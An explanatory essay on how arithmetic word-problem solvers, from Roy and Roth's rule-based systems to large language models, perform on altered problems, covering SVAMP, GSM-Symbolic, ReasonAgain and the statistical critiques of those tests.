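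This test is harsh because the training data includes the original version of every altered problem, so a solver that recognises the story and repeats the calculation will always be wrong. The template solver's 24.2% is therefore a poor estimate of its accuracy on unfamiliar problems in general, but the drop shows how much it depended on familiar wording.

Training on the combined set helped the older solvers only a little. The unit solver scored 69.9% on the combined set, compared with the roughly 65% it would have averaged if its separate scores on the old and altered problems had not changed. The tree solver scored 65.2%, compared with 63% by the same calculation. The unit and tree solvers still failed the problem in which Sam gives marbles to Adam. The template solver now solved that problem but failed the original version.

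Roy and Roth also measured how strongly individual words predict an operation. For each word near a number, they found the proportion p of cases in which each operation applies, and calculated the entropy:

H = −(sum of p × log p over the operations)

The entropy H is 0 if "gave" always goes with subtraction, and 1 (using base-2 logarithms) if it goes equally often with addition and subtraction. The average was 0.34 for the old set and 0.54 for the combined set, so single words had become less informative. The altered problems alone averaged 0.32, so they were about as biased as the originals, and mixing the two sets reduced the bias. Some of the increase may also come from having more text, since a word that appears only once always has an entropy of 0.

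### Objections to the comparison

The test favored the rule solver because half of its transfer rules reverse addition and subtraction when the giver and recipient change places, and many of the altered problems required that reversal. The test did not include other changes, such as adding an irrelevant quantity or rephrasing a problem without changing its answer. The 19-point lead over the unit solver is good evidence that the rules help with changes of operation, but the rule solver might do much worse if a paraphrase caused errors in the tools that find subjects and verbs.

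Another objection is that people wrote the rules and verb lists by hand. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe earlier solvers with hand-defined templates, including ARIS, as "brittle and rigid", and complain about the labelling these solvers require. Roy and Roth reply that their four concepts cover all but four of the problems in their dataset, and the four exceptions need formulas for area. The rules also cover every problem in two of the older collections. But Roy and Roth chose the concepts because they were common in arithmetic word problems, so this coverage was to be expected. Their stronger argument is that wording varies far more than the mathematics behind it, so a short list of rules can serve many different texts.

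The rule solver didn't lead on the old set, but that is less of a concern. Roy's thesis reports a spread of ±1.3 points for the rule solver and ±2.0 for the unit solver, so the 1.8-point difference between them may be due to chance. On Hosseini and colleagues' addition and subtraction problems, the rule solver scored 77.2%, close to the tree solver's 78% in 2015. A 2016 program by Arindam Mitra and Chitta Baral scored 86.1% on the same problems, but it needed much more detailed labelling.

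Its lead on the combined set also depended on which kind of repetition was limited. When the problems shared few words, it scored 66.6% and the unit solver scored 57.5%. When they shared few equation templates, both scored 68.6%.

The rule solver's own loss of 12 points shows that the rules did not remove its dependence on wording. One likely reason is that it still uses the words near each number when it chooses a rule, so "gave" can still push it towards subtraction. Roy and Roth also list its main types of error:

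- **Irrelevant quantities (26%).** Sally has 39 baseball cards, 9 of them torn, and Sara buys 24. The solver compares only units, so it has no reason to leave out the 9.
- **Rates (26%).** The solver does not recognise "earns $46 cleaning a home" as dollars per home.
- **Matching phrases (22%).** In a problem about a relay race, the solver fails to see that "team member" and "people" refer to the same runners.

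The method also needs all the relevant rules before training starts. If too many training problems fall outside the rules, the solver still applies the rules to them and learns false matches between phrases. Roy and Roth expected algebra to be especially difficult because the text often leaves an unknown quantity implicit, with no clear unit, subject or verb for a rule to use.

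## The same question asked of language models

Roy and Roth built their solvers for a single task. Researchers later gave word problems to neural networks, and then to large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. A model could still score well either by doing the arithmetic or by recognizing familiar wording, and researchers have used two kinds of altered problems to tell which.

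Some tests change the calculation a problem requires, as Roy and Roth's did when Sam gave marbles to Adam instead of receiving them, and a solver that misses the edit gets the wrong answer. Other tests keep the calculation the same and change only names, numbers or irrelevant details, to check that the solver doesn't react to something that should make no difference. A solver can pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, a program that ignored every name would still work when Adam became Bob, but it could not work out who gave the marbles to whom.

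### SVAMP

Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, used both kinds of change. To check how much of a problem a solver needed to read, they first trained three neural networks normally, then deleted the question from every test problem. The best network still got 64.4% right on one collection and 77.7% on another, MAWPS, which Subhro Roy had helped compile.

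A network deliberately built without access to word order scored 51.2% and 77.9% on the same collections. It usually based its answer on one word. In one problem, John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, and the network correctly multiplied 3 by 8. When the problem instead gave a total of 24 letters and asked for the number of houses, it still relied on "every" and answered 3 × 24 = 72.

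Patel and colleagues then wrote 1,000 new problems based on 100 old ones for a set called SVAMP, short for "Simple Variations on Arithmetic Math word Problems". Some have a new question, some have new facts that require a different calculation, and some only reorder the text or add an irrelevant quantity. One example reverses who gives three pens to whom, much like the marbles problem that Roy and Roth's older solvers failed on. The best network had scored 82.2% on the collection that supplied the original problems, but it scored 43.8% on SVAMP. It would have scored 57.5% without the problems that had a new question, and 48.3% without those that had been reordered or given an irrelevant quantity. Both kinds of change lowered its score, but it had the most trouble responding to changes in the question.

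Patel and colleagues cite Roy and Roth's 2018 paper once, as an example of a statistical method. They also write that they believe SVAMP is the first challenge set for math word problems, although Roy and Roth had published one three years earlier. Patel and colleagues therefore seem to have arrived at the idea independently.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of language models on altered word problems leaves the steps of the calculation unchanged. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of about 8,500 grade-school problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways and tested 25 models on the resulting problems. In a separate set called GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

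In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Roy and Roth's rule solver had the same weakness in 2018, when it failed to ignore the number of torn cards in a problem about Sally's baseball cards.

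| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. For the stronger models, the evidence for that conclusion comes almost entirely from adding irrelevant clauses to the questions. Changing the names and numbers lowered GPT-4o's score by a tenth of a point, while adding the clauses lowered it by almost 32 points. Worked examples often failed to help. Some models did no better even when given eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause.

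The results also appear to contain copying errors. For instance, both versions of Llama 3 8B score 74.6% on the questions with new names and numbers, although their scores on the original questions differ by 13 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues cite neither Roy and Roth nor SVAMP, but they do cite a study on language models that Roth had co-authored four months earlier. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025), a paper on language models' mistakes in word problems, still cites Roy and Roth's *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*.

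### Roth's two studies of 2024

The study that Mirzadeh and colleagues cite is *A Peek into Token Bias* by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024). A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as a unit. A model has token bias if changing some tokens without changing the logic shifts its answers in a predictable direction. In one example, the researchers used a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest three of twenty-five horses when only five can race at a time. They replaced the horses with bunnies or other animals, and in some versions also changed the numbers.

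They then compared each original puzzle with its altered copy. A model that reasons but sometimes slips should fail only the copy about as often as it fails only the original. If n₁₂ is the number of pairs in which it solves only the original and n₂₁ the number in which it solves only the copy, the test statistic is

z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) ÷ √(n₂₁ + n₁₂).

For example, 30 pairs of the first type and 10 of the second would give a z of about −3.2, which chance would rarely produce. GPT-4 and Claude solved the original puzzle significantly more often than the altered ones. This is good evidence that familiar words helped, but not that the models relied on them alone. The evidence is stronger where only the animals changed, because thirty-six animals in races of six could be a harder puzzle.

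In *ReasonAgain*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), with Roth as last author, returned to word problems. They had GPT-4o replace the numbers in a question with named blanks and write a short Python program to calculate the answer. If the program gave the right answer for the original numbers, GPT-4o proposed five new sets of numbers and rewrote the question for each, and the program calculated the new answers. The program works much like an equation template, although here it is used to create problems rather than solve them. Yu and colleagues discuss SVAMP and GSM-Symbolic but not Roth's own altered problems from 2018.

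The method produced usable programs for 1,121 of 2,000 grade-school questions and 268 of 1,000 questions from MATH, a harder set. The results below are for the grade-school questions, and the models wrote out their steps before answering.

| Model | Original questions | All variants | Variants of questions first answered correctly | Questions first answered correctly, with all five variants solved |
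|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 75.7% | 79.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.3% | 69.6% | 75.3% | 48.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.0% | 49.5% | 63.8% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54.8% | 43.5% | 70.0% | 48.1% |

Yu and colleagues do not state clearly what the last column is a percentage of. GPT-4-Turbo solved only 43.5% of all variants, so it could not have solved all five variants of 48.1% of all questions. The column must therefore count only questions that the model first answered correctly. For GPT-4o, that comes to about 55% of all questions.

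Three reviewers checked a sample and found errors in 8 of 100 grade-school cases and 17 of 100 from MATH. Some variants had negative values where only positive ones made sense, and some programs did not capture the right reasoning. Yu and colleagues reply that the models scored far below what these errors could explain. That is fair for the 58.8% figure, but faulty cases could account for much of GPT-4o's 18-point fall.

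GSM-Symbolic gives more reason for doubt, because the same model's score barely fell on its variants of questions from the same collection. Mirzadeh and colleagues set the number ranges by hand, required sensible values such as whole-number answers, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right. *ReasonAgain* left the choice of numbers to GPT-4o, so much of the drop it reports may come from awkward numbers or bad rewrites.

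GPT-4-Turbo's starting score also looks wrong, because it is more than 30 points below that of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on easy questions. The scoring program may have failed to read many of its answers. According to the paper's introduction, GPT-4-Turbo failed over half the variants of questions it could answer. But in the results, this is true only on MATH when the model answered without writing out its steps.

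### Chance, large numbers and ambiguous clauses

Critics have concentrated on GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck that a model's score varied from one set of 100 variants to the next. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that chance alone would produce such variation. If a model has probability p of answering each of N questions correctly, the variance of the number it gets right is N × p × (1 − p). For Phi-3.5-mini, with p = 0.821 and N = 100, this gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points, compared with the reported 3.4.

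They also noticed that the variants could have larger numbers. In the one template printed in full, the original question has 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in plain addition, and found that mistakes became more common with more digits and more carrying. From this they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for smaller numbers. The 4.5-point gap is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on GSM-Symbolic as a whole, although one template is not enough to represent all hundred.

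In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a grade-school question should get it right every time, whatever names it uses, so chance should play almost no part. They also report that Gemma 2 9B, one of the models they tested, did 98.3% of its written calculations correctly on the variants, compared with 98.9% on the originals. Arithmetic errors are therefore unlikely to explain large drops, but small errors across several steps could still lower a score by a few points.

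Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models, all open, using a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Performance changed significantly between originals and variants for only 8 of the 20, and larger numbers accounted for the change in half of those. This weakens the general claim about names and numbers, but they did not examine the irrelevant clauses, where the drops were much bigger.

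*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 rerun of the 2024 test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the questions with added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. Scores fell by about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked each clause and kept only the 117 of 945 questions whose added clauses were plainly irrelevant. On these, the three models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points.

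Some of the rejected clauses were clearly unfair. One said that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which would change the score. Since even GPT-4o did well on the filtered questions, ambiguity may explain much of its original drop. But a language model chose which clauses to remove, and it may have removed the ones that mislead language models. A second model would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, although the drop was still too small to distinguish from zero. The 117 questions may also be too few to detect a real loss of a few points, though they are enough to detect a loss of 32.

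Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, avoided some of this ambiguity by building each problem from a graph of its quantities, so they knew which ones were irrelevant. The irrelevant quantities still made the models worse at both choosing steps and doing the arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors helped, even on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Noise*, tested open models such as Llama and Qwen on messy versions of grade-school problems and report that language models still often struggle to filter out irrelevant details. The near-perfect results for Claude therefore may not apply to smaller models or messier text.

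### How people do on altered problems

A fair comparison would also allow for human mistakes, because people make the same kind of mistake as a model that subtracts the small kiwis. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites psychology studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems.

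People and models can also react in opposite ways. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) describes a test that changes the calculation, as Roy and Roth's did. In the original problems, people worked together, so the total output depended on how many there were. In the altered versions, they walked together, so the distance did not. The human participants found the new versions easier, while the models' accuracy fell. In 52.8% of their wrong answers, the models used the old method and included the number of people in the calculation. This error is closer than anything in GSM-Symbolic to what Roy and Roth found with "give", and neither chance nor large numbers would explain it well. The models date from 2024, however, and newer ones may do better.

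### Roth's present view and the case against it

Roth has since moved from testing models to arguing about how to use them. In a lecture for the University of Edinburgh's *CDT in NLP Distinguished Lecture Series* (2025), he argued that people confuse fluent language with understanding and reasoning. He proposed using language models for what they do well and leaving decisions to "special purpose models and solvers". He gave a similar lecture, *On Reasoning & Retrieving LLMs*, at Duke University the following February. In both abstracts he describes the obstacles to reliable decisions, from computational complexity to disorganised real data, as fundamental and expects them to last.

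Appen, a company that supplies data for AI, interviewed Roth. By its summary, he defines a reasoning problem as one whose answer can be derived or proved in a formal system. He holds that a language model alone cannot solve every class of such problems, but that a larger system can. In that system, the model interprets the text and translates it into a suitable form, and a specialised solver does the planning, scheduling or checking. Roth also worries about errors that go unnoticed. A wrong answer to a familiar question is obvious, but someone who asks for a financial analysis drawn from several databases may have no way to check it.

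The 2015 tree solver already divided the work this way, between learned classifiers and a rule-bound search. Roth describes his research on constraints as "establishing the foundations of Neuro-Symbolic AI", which combines learned models with explicit rules or solvers.

AI's recent successes in mathematics are the obvious challenge to this view. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt in May 2026. The model could not have copied the solution, because none existed, and a proof is a clear case of reasoning under Roth's own definition. Anyone who maintains that language models can only repeat steps from their training data has to explain such results.

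The proof does not refute Roth's narrower claim that a model alone cannot solve every class of problem. It also provides little evidence about consistency, which altered problems measure. Mathematicians can check a proof and discard failed attempts, so one success is enough. Someone who asks a model to add up invoices usually gets one answer and needs it to be right, even when the invoices include irrelevant details.

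Ivanova and colleagues make the strongest objection to reading altered-problem tests as evidence against reasoning. They divide solving a word problem into two steps, translating the text into operations and carrying them out. They argue that only the translation requires reasoning and that the arithmetic is mechanical, so a model that chooses the right operations but fails to carry a digit has still reasoned correctly. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* extends the defence to errors in translation. If a question includes the detail that some of the fruit is unusually small, a model can reasonably treat it as relevant, because people don't usually mention irrelevant details.

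Appen's researchers argue that changing the names and numbers in a problem can expose a model that merely matches patterns, but that passing such a test does not prove the model reasons. The tests are therefore useful for finding faults but poor at settling whether models reason.

Part of the dispute is about what to call reasoning. Roth uses the word for solving problems that a formal system can solve, and he would often give those problems to a solver. He is content to let the language model translate the question into formal terms. Ivanova and colleagues call that translation reasoning, and they suggest giving the model a calculator for the rest. For school arithmetic, the two proposals lead to nearly the same system. They could differ more on long planning problems, where Roth expects a model without a solver to be unreliable. Grade-school questions with new names and numbers are too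 short to test that.
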